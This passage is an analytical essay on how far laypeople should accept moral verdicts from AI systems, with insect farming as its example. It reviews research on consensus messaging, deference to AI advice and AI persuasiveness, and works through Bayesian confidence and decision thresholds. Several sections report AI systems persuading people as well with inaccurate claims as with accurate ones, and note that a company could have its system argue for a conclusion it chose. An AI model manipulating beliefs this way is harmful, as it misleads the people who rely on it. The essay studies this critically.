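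This kind of indirect effect is hard to establish because researchers can randomly assign who reads the message, but not who raises their estimate afterwards. People who raise their estimates a lot may simply be more open to anything they hear about the climate. Their beliefs would then shift more than other people's even if the estimates had no influence. Studies of other subjects have not settled the matter. *Changes in perceived scientific consensus shift beliefs about climate change* extends the model to the safety of genetically modified food. *Highlighting consensus among medical scientists increases public support for vaccines* reports an effect of 0.44 on support for vaccines, but its control group had only 43 people. A later series of studies on vaccination raised estimates of the consensus by about 10 percentage points but found, in the words of its title, *Strong correlational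 but no causal evidence*.

On climate change, the dispute is now mostly about how much messages about the scientific consensus change beliefs. In the 27-country test and two earlier meta-analyses, which pool the results of many experiments, the messages changed beliefs a little, about a fifth as much as they changed estimates of scientific agreement, or less. This small effect may be quite reasonable, because participants in the 27 countries already thought, on average, that 85 per cent of scientists agreed, and learning that the figure is 97 per cent should not change anyone's view of the climate very much.

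None of these experiments tests whether people respond to signs of trustworthiness, because everyone who read the message was told about a consensus that deserved trust. To test this, researchers would also have to describe a consensus that didn't deserve it, such as one in which an oil company had paid all the scientists. According to van der Linden and colleagues, people tend to process such messages by the rule of thumb that "consensus implies correctness", unless something motivates them to think harder. That rule works fairly well for climate science, but it would work badly for a report that a thousand AI systems agree about insects if most of them were copies.

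### Political identity

Conservatives who hear about the climate consensus have rarely dismissed it or become more sceptical, which is evidence against the idea that people mainly protect their political identity. In the 2019 experiment, conservatives and people who disbelieved in climate change moved towards the consensus more than others. Van der Linden and colleagues also found few signs in earlier research that messages backfire. In the 27-country test, participants on the right and those with less trust in climate scientists likewise changed their estimates more.

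The main reason seems to be that they started with lower estimates. When two people start with an estimate of 75 per cent, the one on the left is likely to raise it more than the one on the right. So identity still affects how much weight people give to the same information, even though the groups end up closer together.

Few people have yet made their view of mealworms part of their politics, which gives the insect question an advantage, though that could change quickly if one party proposed a ban. But to accept the conclusion about insects, people would have to change what they count as wrong, and perhaps what they eat, whereas a message about consensus only requires them to correct their estimate of how many experts agree.

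### Admiring advice from AI

Several well-known studies of AI moral advice ask people to rate advice or advisers, which measures admiration but doesn't show whether anyone would change her mind. Eyal Aharoni and colleagues published an early one in 2024, using a model that is now old. *AI's moral musings seem more convincing than humans'* (Reynolds, 2024) reports that 286 people read ten pairs of passages explaining why some act was or wasn't wrong, without knowing that an AI had written one passage in each pair. They rated the AI's passages as more virtuous, intelligent and trustworthy, and agreed with them more often. Once they knew an AI was involved, about 80 per cent could pick out its passage more than half the time. The researchers suspect that the quality of its writing gave it away.

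Danica Dillion and colleagues (2025) compared a language model's answers to moral quandaries with those of Kwame Anthony Appiah, a philosopher who writes an ethics column for the *New York Times*. People rated the model's answers as more trustworthy, reliable and nuanced than his, according to Scientific American's *Please Don’t Take Moral Advice from ChatGPT*. The study's title rightly calls this "perceived moral expertise". Readers can judge which of two columns is clearer and kinder even if they can't tell whether small harms add up, so their judgment isn't evidence that the column's author knows the answer.

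Simon Myers and Jim Everett (2025) found that when people knew whether a moral adviser was a human or an AI, they rated the human as more trustworthy, even if both gave identical advice. They also expected AI advisers to be more utilitarian, and they distrusted utilitarian advisers. The insect conclusion sounds utilitarian because it counts equal suffering equally and adds up small harms. Many people would therefore probably distrust AI systems that reached it.

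Some of this distrust could be reasonable. If someone expects AI systems to favour utilitarian answers whether or not they are true, she learns very little from hearing one. But her expectation might be wrong, and distrusting an adviser because of its conclusion looks much like what Kahan's participants did with climate authors.

### Following advice from AI

A person can say she distrusts an adviser and still follow its advice, so researchers have to measure reliance, meaning how far people's answers move towards the advice. Sebastian Krügel and colleagues did this in 2023 with an early version of ChatGPT, which gave contradictory advice on different occasions about whether to sacrifice one person to save others. People's judgments moved towards whichever advice they were shown. According to Scientific American, they underestimated how much it had influenced them.

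In *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, Landes, Francis and Everett (2026) ran three studies at the University of Kent to find out whether people follow AI moral advice because they see the reasons for it or because they defer to the adviser. The studies used everyday dilemmas. In one dilemma, a man has agreed to sell his laptop to his uncle for $200 and then finds he could get $300 online. GPT-4o wrote four sentences of advice in favour of each option.

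In the first study, 189 people read advice on six dilemmas and gave their own answers on a 100-point scale from selfish to altruistic. Those who read selfish advice gave answers about 13 points more selfish than those who read altruistic advice. Some were told the advice came from ChatGPT, others that it came from a man with a doctorate in philosophy. Participants rated the philosopher as more reliable, but they did not follow his advice more closely than ChatGPT's.

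The second study, with 490 people, tested whether an adviser's bad record affects how much people are influenced by later advice. Participants first put their own questions to a system called AdviceAI, which the researchers had secretly told to give some of them useless answers. It told one person, whose teammates weren't doing their share, to try daily interpretive dance and at least three varieties of potted plant. On a scale from −50 to 50, people rated the quality of the useless version at −33 and the useful version at 38. Both groups then read the same sensible-looking advice about a dilemma they had already answered. Their answers shifted by 18.5 points on average, and the researchers found no sign that the group with the useless adviser shifted less.

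This counts against the comparison with science, because laypeople are supposed to rely on a source's record. These people noticed the record and remembered it when they rated the system, but apparently did not use it when deciding what to think. They may have had a good reason, since anyone can understand the laptop dilemma and a bad adviser can still give a good argument.

Landes and colleagues varied the arguments in a third study, with 663 people. Everyone used the good version of AdviceAI, which then recommended the selfish option with sensible reasons, with no reasons, or with absurd ones, such as that the laptop might become sentient and feel underappreciated at $200. Absurd reasons moved people about 7 points towards the altruistic option. Sensible reasons worked no better than none. Across those two groups, the average answer on the same −50 to 50 scale went from 25.3 to 16.9, or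 8.4 points more selfish. The researchers conclude that people defer to moral advice from AI whenever it seems good enough. Krügel and colleagues similarly found in 2026 that adding a justification to ChatGPT's advice did not make it more persuasive.

The third study may understate how much reasons matter. In place of reasons, the version without them restated the dilemma, including the fact that the laptop would fetch $300 online. That is the main reason for selling it there, so this group was reminded of it too. The study also had no group that answered twice without advice, to show how much people change their answers anyway. Most people would learn much more from arguments about larvae, so reasons might matter more there.

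Landes and colleagues treat deference as the worrying result and being moved by reasons as the good one. That standard doesn't work for a layperson facing the insect conclusion, because she can't follow the systems' reasoning. She can accept the conclusion only by deferring, so her acceptance should be judged by whether she would also have deferred to a worse source. By that test, the second study is more troubling than the third.

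People rarely check scientists' records either, but that is fairly safe because journals, universities and regulators remove many of the bad sources before the public hears from them. Believing any AI system that seemed good enough would be much safer if someone screened those systems in the same way. At present, anyone can ask whichever system she likes about insects without that screening.

### Why being convinced is weak evidence

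A layperson might hope to avoid deference by letting the systems explain their conclusions until she is convinced. How much this helps depends on how good the systems are at convincing people of things that aren't true.

AI systems are good at convincing people. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues), a preprint from June 2026 with a follow-up in September, reports four experiments with 6,923 people and almost 19,000 text conversations. In three of them, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, spent about 14 minutes discussing it with a person or an AI arguing for it, and rated it again. The researchers did not tell them which they were talking to. Compared with a control group that chatted about something non-political, ordinary members of the public moved participants 4.7 points towards the proposal,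 professional canvassers 6.9, elite debaters (including four world champions) 8.3, and AI systems about 13. Of the people who had opposed a proposal, 48 per cent supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24 to 34 per cent across the human groups.

The fourth experiment measured how much of a £1 bonus participants gave to Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years increased the average gift by about 7 pence, and Claude Opus 4.6 increased it by about 21 pence.

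The AI systems seem to have won mainly because they could say more. They wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, whereas debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI systems to human speed and length, the systems made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and did no better than coached debaters. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion. People also had little idea when they were hearing falsehoods, as the share of a speaker's claims that were inaccurate had almost no correlation (0.05) with listeners' sense that the speaker had lied or made things up.

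Bayes' theorem shows why this should worry someone who has just been convinced. Suppose she starts at even odds on a claim, and a debater would convince her of it half the time if it were true and a fifth of the time if it were false. If he convinces her, she should be about 71 per cent confident. Now suppose an AI system would convince her 90 per cent of the time if the claim were true and 80 per cent of the time if it were false. If it convinces her, she should be only about 53 per cent confident, although she will probably feel surer than she did with the debater. These figures are invented, and Hackenburg and colleagues could not measure the real ones, because nobody knows which of the policies are right. But if false claims persuade nearly as well as true ones, the real figures may well be closer to the second case.

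Skill at persuasion does not make a system's own verdict less reliable. If the layperson has separate grounds to think that a system argues only for conclusions it has good reason to accept, its eloquence does no harm and may help her understand. The danger is that someone else chooses the conclusion it argues for. In the Kent studies, the same model wrote advice for both sides, and people moved towards whichever side the researchers had picked for them. Hackenburg and colleagues also cite experiments in which AI talked people out of conspiracy theories and others in which it talked people into them. A company that wanted the public to accept insect farming could have its system argue for it, and the conversation might feel just as convincing as if the system had reached that conclusion itself.

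Changes of mind in a single conversation mostly don't last. When Hackenburg and colleagues asked 2,782 of their participants again, typically ten months later, the AI systems' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The Kent studies recorded people's answers only within a single session, so they didn't measure whether changes lasted. This fading also makes it harder for a layperson to test a system by counting how many of the changes it made in her views she still endorses months later. She may have dropped a view because she thought better of it or because she forgot the argument, so she would need to reread the argument before counting the dropped view against the system.

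### What a better experiment would look like

To show that people accept moral conclusions from AI for the right reasons, researchers would have to separate how trustworthy a system is from how persuasive it is. For the insect question, they could ask people's views beforehand, show them a verdict from a group of AI systems, and vary the following at random:

1. **Record.** The systems' advice on earlier cases that participants could judge for themselves was either sensible or poor.
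2. **Stake.** The developer either would or would not profit from people believing the verdict.
3. **Independence.** The systems came either from ten separate training efforts or from a single one, copied ten times.
4. **Persuasion.** The report was either three plain sentences or several fluent pages with dozens of claims.
5. **Verdict.** The systems found insect farming either seriously wrong or harmless.

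Another group would see no verdict. If people accept verdicts for the right reasons, they should be more willing to believe systems that have a good record, that have no stake in the answer, or that are independent of each other. The length and fluency of the report should make little difference if people can't assess the claims in it. People may reasonably find one verdict more plausible from the start, but they should count a poor record against the systems whichever verdict the systems reach.

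The researchers should look at how people's answers change rather than at what people say influenced them. Participants in the third Kent study said that sensible reasons made them rethink more than a bare recommendation did, but their answers moved no further. It would also help to put the systems' records behind a link and count how many people open it, since nobody will show people these records outside the laboratory.

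Some weeks later, the researchers could tell half the participants that the record was false. Landes, Voinea and Uszkai (2024) explain why this would help in *Rage against the authority machines*. Someone who believes it is raining because a friend said so has reason to doubt it if the friend turns out to be unreliable, but someone who looked out of the window after the friend pointed does not. Likewise, people who accepted the verdict on trust should become less confident when they learn that the record was false, while people who came to understand why small harms add up can remain as confident as before. People whom the report persuaded without their understanding why might also remain confident, so the researchers would need to ask everyone to apply the principle to new cases or find the flaw in a bad argument for it.

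A layperson can make a similar check on her own. Before reading the systems' arguments, she can look at the systems' record, who paid for them and how independent they are, and write down how confident these facts would make her in whatever verdict the systems reached. If she is much more confident after reading, the difference came from the arguments or their presentation, and she should ask whether she can judge the arguments.

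## Deciding how far to accept the conclusion

A layperson who has written down how confident the systems' record makes her still has to decide what to do with that figure. She isn't limited to believing that insect farming is seriously wrong or ignoring the systems altogether. She can accept their conclusion to different degrees:

1. She can investigate, taking the verdict as a reason to look into a question she had never considered.
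2. She can shift her confidence, so that she thinks the conclusion more likely than before but perhaps still unlikely.
3. She can act cautiously, for example by not buying fish raised on mealworms in case the conclusion is true.
4. She can act as if it were true, making choices that would be foolish otherwise, such as leaving a good job at an insect farm.
5. She can bind others, by supporting a law that makes farmers act on it too.

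People often use moral advice without simply deferring to it. Nguyen describes someone who is hurt by his spouse's remark and wonders if he is being oversensitive. He asks a sensible friend, who also thinks the remark was malicious, and this makes him sure enough to raise it that evening.

### Replacing one's reasons or weighing them

How far the layperson's confidence should move depends partly on what she does with the reasons she already had. Suppose she has always thought that slight discomforts never add up to anything serious. Under preemption, an authority's view replaces her own reasons on the question. She would still remember them but would stop counting them, much as a driver who stops at a red light because the law requires it doesn't weigh the law against being in a hurry. On the rival total evidence view, she weighs the authority's word together with her other reasons, as one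 more reason and perhaps a very strong one.

The philosopher Linda Zagzebski adapted preemption from Raz's account of political authority. The main argument for it is that a layperson who gives extra weight to a more reliable source, but sometimes overrules it, will be right less often than if she always followed it. When she follows the source, she is right as often as it is, but when she overrules it, she is right only as often as she would be alone. Zagzebski cites experiments with a light that flashes green 75 per cent of the time and red otherwise. Rats always predict green, so they are right 75 per cent of the time. People predict green about 75 per cent of the time, so they are right only about 62.5 per cent of the time (0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25).

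Lackey replies that people could match the rats without preemption, by giving the source's word so much weight that it always outweighs their other reasons. They could even do better than the rats by following the source except when its claim is highly doubtful. Zagzebski herself discusses a doctor who tells a patient to take 4,000 pills an hour. She says the patient can stop treating him as an authority, because the patient is surer that the pills would harm her than that he is a good guide to her health. Lackey thinks this comparison is just weighing the evidence. That seems right, but the exception for doubtful claims works only as well as a person's sense of what is doubtful. Almost anyone can tell that taking 4,000 pills an hour is absurd, but many people would also find moral concern for mealworms absurd, and plenty of slaveholders thought the same of abolition.

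Lackey thinks we should treat every expert as an adviser, whose word is evidence for us to weigh. Jurors already treat expert witnesses this way. Nearly every American hospital has an ethics consultant, who typically helps doctors and families think through their options instead of giving them a verdict. A good adviser explains clearly, listens and answers questions, and Lackey points out that we can recognise these qualities even when we can't tell which expert is right. Recognising them is less helpful with AI, because a language model can explain a false conclusion as clearly and patiently as a true one.

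*Epistemic Deference to AI* (Lange, 2025) argues that preemption is more dangerous with AI than with human experts. Users who know how well a system performs may assume that it has considered their own reasons. Systems also show few of the signs, such as hesitation, that reveal when human experts are beyond their expertise. People may also give up their own reasons without getting any in return. For example, a doctor who accepts an AI system's diagnosis may not know which features of the scan led to it. The last two points apply better to systems that classify images than to language models, whose answers do include hedges and explanations, though the explanations may not show how the model reached its answer.

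Lange recommends deferring by default to a system that has proved reliable, but not in any of these situations:

1. The question lies outside the domain in which people have validated the system.
2. There is evidence that the system is biased or keeps making errors.
3. A comparably reliable person or system disagrees.
4. The user has reasons of her own that the system plausibly did not consider.

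Lange presents this rule as a total evidence view, but it works more like preemption with exceptions, because the user either defers or doesn't. In the insect case, the first exception alone rules out deference, since nobody has validated an AI system on whether tiny harms add up. A source that doesn't deserve deference may still deserve some weight, but Lange's rule doesn't specify how much.

### Which approach suits science and which suits AI

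Worsnip thinks preemption is most plausible when experts are nearly unanimous or when the layperson can't competently judge the evidence. Both conditions hold for climate science. Someone without training who doesn't weigh the climate data herself isn't ignoring evidence, because she couldn't responsibly draw any conclusion from it. Scientific truths can also sound absurd, so the absurdity of a claim is a much weaker reason to doubt a whole field than to doubt one doctor.

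For well-established science, though, weighing leads to almost the same beliefs as preemption. Suppose a layperson thinks a claim is 30 per cent likely, and a source that is right 999 times in 1,000 confirms it. By Bayes' theorem, she should then be more than 99 per cent confident, so her own reasons still count but make no practical difference.

The two approaches lead to very different results when the layperson doesn't know how reliable the source is. Jäger (2022), in *Epistemic Authority*, reports that moderate critics of preemption accept it when a layperson is clueless and knows that the authority is highly reliable. He also retells a story from the philosopher J. M. Bocheński, who as a trainee pilot had carefully planned a flight that crossed a certain point at 9,500 feet. His instructor called this nonsense and, without explaining, told him to take a different route at 5,500 feet.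 Bocheński might have noticed something the instructor had missed, but he obeyed with good reason, because the instructor knew the route by heart and had presumably landed safely many times. No AI system has a similar record on questions like the one about insects, so the layperson should weigh its verdict instead of letting it replace her own reasons.

The best argument for preemption on moral questions is that people have strong motives to fool themselves about such questions. Lackey considers someone who knows that she is bad at noticing sexism and that a colleague is excellent at it. If she weighs the colleague's word against her own impressions, her sexism may distort the weighing too. Sliwa, whom Lackey quotes, thinks moral advice is useful because it ends reflection, and more reflection would give a biased person more chances to rationalise the advice away. A layperson who likes cheap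 fish might be in this position. She may also be incompetent in Worsnip's sense, since she has no practice in judging tiny harms to trillions of larvae.

This is a good argument for giving her own reasons little weight, but it doesn't show that she should give much weight to what the systems say. In Lackey's example, the woman already knows that her colleague is good at spotting sexism. If the layperson and the systems may both be clueless about insects, she gains nothing by replacing her guess with theirs. The figure she wrote down before reading the systems' arguments guards against her bias, as long as she sticks to it.

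AI systems can also be useful advisers before anyone knows how reliable their verdicts are. Jäger describes a "Socratic authority", who may not know the answer to a question but helps others understand it better by giving them new reasons and showing how their existing ones fit together. A system could ask the layperson whether she would let a million people lose a minute's sleep to spare one person a sleepless night, and then point out what her answer implies about larvae. She can judge for herself whether the comparison is good.

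### Working out how confident to be

Suppose the layperson is 30 per cent confident that insect farming is seriously wrong, and a group of AI systems then says that it is. The group is as reliable about morals as Goldman's expert, who accepted 80 per cent of true claims and 20 per cent of false ones. Of 1,000 claims that are each as likely to be true as this one, about 300 would be true and 700 false. The group would affirm about 240 of the true claims and 140 of the false ones. Since about 240 of the 380 claims it affirms would be true, her confidence should rise to about 63 per cent.

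Suppose she thinks there is only an even chance that the source is this reliable, and that otherwise its verdict is a coin toss. She should expect it to affirm 65 per cent of true claims, halfway between 80 and 50, and 35 per cent of false ones. It would then affirm 195 true claims and 245 false ones, so her confidence in a claim it affirms should rise only to 195/440, or about 0.44.

An unreliable source might answer as if by coin toss, condemn any practice that harms a neglected group whether or not the practice is wrong, or be wrong as often as a reliable source is right. The table compares these possibilities with preemption, under which she would set aside her own probability of 0.30 and start from even odds.

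| What she thinks of the source | Her confidence after its verdict |
|---|---|
| Reliable, and its word replaces her own reasons | 0.80 |
| Reliable, and she weighs its word with her own reasons | 0.63 |
| Even chance that it is reliable, otherwise a coin toss | 0.44 |
| Even chance that it is reliable, otherwise it always sides with neglected groups | 0.39 |
| Even chance that it is reliable, otherwise it is usually wrong | 0.30 |

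In science, she can use an independent check to find out which row applies. Suppose a weather forecaster seems equally likely to be 80 per cent reliable or to be tossing a coin. If he gets eight out of ten forecasts right, the chance that he is reliable rises to about 87 per cent, and after a few hundred forecasts she would be almost certain which he is. Moral questions provide no such record, and a high score on settled cases leaves her about as unsure as before, because a system could get one by repeating accepted views. The 0.44 calculation therefore suits a source without an independent check.

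The even chance that the source is reliable is only a guess. She would end up at 0.35 if she put it at one in five, and at 0.50 if she put it at two in three.

The verdict should also lower her confidence that the systems are reliable, from 0.50 to 0.43, because she considered the conclusion unlikely. If they had affirmed something she thought only 1 per cent likely, that confidence would fall to 0.29, and the claim would become only about 2 per cent likely. Someone who weighs verdicts this way therefore needs no special rule for absurd advice such as the doctor's 4,000 pills.

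One drawback of weighing is that people who start far apart may stay far apart. If a farmer starts at 0.05 and an animal campaigner at 0.70, the 0.44 calculation takes them to 0.09 and 0.81. A source that was right 999 times in 1,000 would bring both above 0.98, which is roughly what happens when people accept well-tested science. Preemption would also bring them together here, at 0.80, but only because both would be assuming that the systems were reliable.

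### Acting on the figure

Jäger notes that people choose their authorities more carefully when more is at stake. How confident a person needs to be before acting depends on which mistake would be worse. Suppose taking a step would cause a loss of *C* if the conclusion is false, and not taking it would cause a loss of *H* if the conclusion is true. The step is worth taking when her confidence is greater than *C* / (*C* + *H*). The losses in the next table are invented, and only the comparison within each row matters.

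| Step | Cost of taking it if the conclusion is false | Cost of not taking it if the conclusion is true | Confidence needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not buying fish raised on mealworms | 1 | 9 | 0.10 |
| Leaving a good job at an insect farm | 1 | 1 | 0.50 |
| Banning insect farming | 3 | 1 | 0.75 |

At 0.44, the layperson should stop buying the fish, but keep her job for now and not support a ban. By these figures, she should have stopped buying it before she consulted the systems, since 0.30 was already enough. The verdict may still have been useful if it got her to think about larvae at all.

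With a confidence of 0.63, she should leave her job. Only preemption would make her confident enough to support a ban, and even then farmers should have a vote on it. A smaller measure, such as a three-year halt to new farms, would require less confidence because it would ruin fewer people if the systems turned out to be wrong.

She can also use these thresholds to decide whether to investigate further. Suppose she could consult a second group of systems, trained separately, whose reliability is just as uncertain. Its agreement would raise her confidence from 0.44 to about 0.60, and its disagreement would lower it back to 0.30. Neither answer would change what fish she buys, but agreement would give her enough reason to leave her job. So a second opinion is worth some trouble for the job decision but not for the fish. It would be weaker evidence if the two groups had learned from much of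 the same material.

The layperson should scrutinize estimates of harm as closely as the confidence placed in the conclusion. Someone might say that if insect farming is wrong, continuing it is a thousand times worse than banning it needlessly. A ban would then be justified if the probability that insect farming is wrong were above about 0.001. Almost any doubt about the practice would meet that threshold, so the AI systems' verdict would hardly affect the decision. If the estimate of harm also came from the systems, the layperson should treat it as another of their moral claims. She should also look for serious harms that a ban could cause. For example, if fish farms replaced larvae with wild-caught fish, a ban could cause a lot of suffering too.

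Someone who wants to impose a moral conclusion on others also needs to be able to answer their questions about it. Lackey describes an oncologist who tells a patient that he has pancreatic cancer, solely on the word of a competent colleague who reviewed the scans. The oncologist may know the diagnosis is correct, but Lackey thinks she shouldn't assert it as an expert, because she can't answer questions about it. A minister who banned insect farming because AI systems had called it wrong would be in the same position if a farmer asked why small harms add up.

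### Signs of accepting too much

One sign that people are accepting too much is that a source has passed no independent test. Its developer may have written the tests it passed, other AI systems may have marked them, or the systems may only have endorsed one another's answers. A layperson can ask who wrote the questions, who marked the answers and whether any system has ever failed. If none has, passing tells her very little. She can also end up in a runaway echo chamber if she chooses a system because its verdicts sound right to her.

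Another sign is that people dismiss objections because the source is superior. This can be reasonable in cardiology, where patients' recoveries show that cardiologists know more than laypeople do. But if someone objects that small harms don't add up, telling her that the systems are much cleverer than she is and have surely thought of that doesn't answer her, because it's in doubt whether they judge such questions better than she does. She should ask for their reply to the objection, and if she can't follow it, she should ask whether people who disagree with the conclusion think the reply is good. Lackey points out that if experts really did give preemptive reasons, an expert could answer any challenge by saying that he is the authority.

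It is also a bad sign if someone can't name anything a system might say that would make her trust it less. Lackey gives the example of a churchgoer who treats his pastor as a moral authority and believes him when he says that women are morally inferior to men. Under preemption, later evidence about women could not change the churchgoer's mind, because the pastor's word would already have replaced it.

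People who accept too much may find it hard to recover. Lackey notes that someone who eventually rejects an authority may have spent years ignoring evidence she now needs. Lange worries that specialists who always defer to AI will lose the skill to check it, and Worsnip says that habitual deference can keep people from developing the judgment they would need to stop deferring. This matters more with AI systems than with most human advisers, because developers keep replacing the systems. A person who stopped making moral judgments when she had a good system might not notice that the next one was worse.

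### Signs of accepting too little

Some people will refuse to believe anything AI systems say about morals until they understand it. The philosopher Bernard Williams, whom Lackey quotes, thought nobody would accept that a student might have some reason to believe his professor's moral conclusion without following the professor's reasoning. A layperson can agree with Williams and still treat the systems' claims fairly if she demands understanding only for the moral ones. She accepts too little if she also won't believe their count of farmed larvae without visiting the farms, or their account of the larvae's nervous systems without studying neuroscience, since she has never demanded this of scientists. Even for the moral claims, understanding is a lot to demand before she raises her probability for the conclusion from 0.30 to 0.44, which would still leave her thinking it is probably false.

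Others reject only the conclusions they dislike. Worsnip argues that people need good evidence before dismissing a source as untrustworthy or all the experts as biased, and that they should be just as critical of the sources they prefer. The layperson can test whether she is being selective by imagining that the same systems had called insect farming harmless. By the 0.44 calculation, that verdict should have lowered her confidence that insect farming is wrong from 0.30 to about 0.19. If she would have taken it to settle the question, but dismisses the actual verdict on the grounds that machines have no moral knowledge, she is judging the source by its conclusion.

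Distrust is often justified, however. Lange thinks that few current AI systems meet the conditions for deference, but that some medical imaging systems come close because people have tested them rigorously on a narrow task. A reasonable sceptic can say what would change her mind about the insect verdict. She might be persuaded if versions of the systems trained on very different values reached the same conclusion, or if philosophers who had argued against it in print came to accept it. If she keeps adding demands as the systems meet the old ones, she is probably not responding to evidence.

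*Making sense of epistemic authority* (2025) asks whether people who reject preemption have any duty to believe experts. On the total evidence view, the layperson has a duty to give the systems' word the weight it deserves, as she does with any other evidence. That weight may be very small, but if she stays at exactly 0.30 after hearing the verdict, she is treating the systems as equally likely to condemn insect farming whether or not it is wrong, and she needs a reason for that too.
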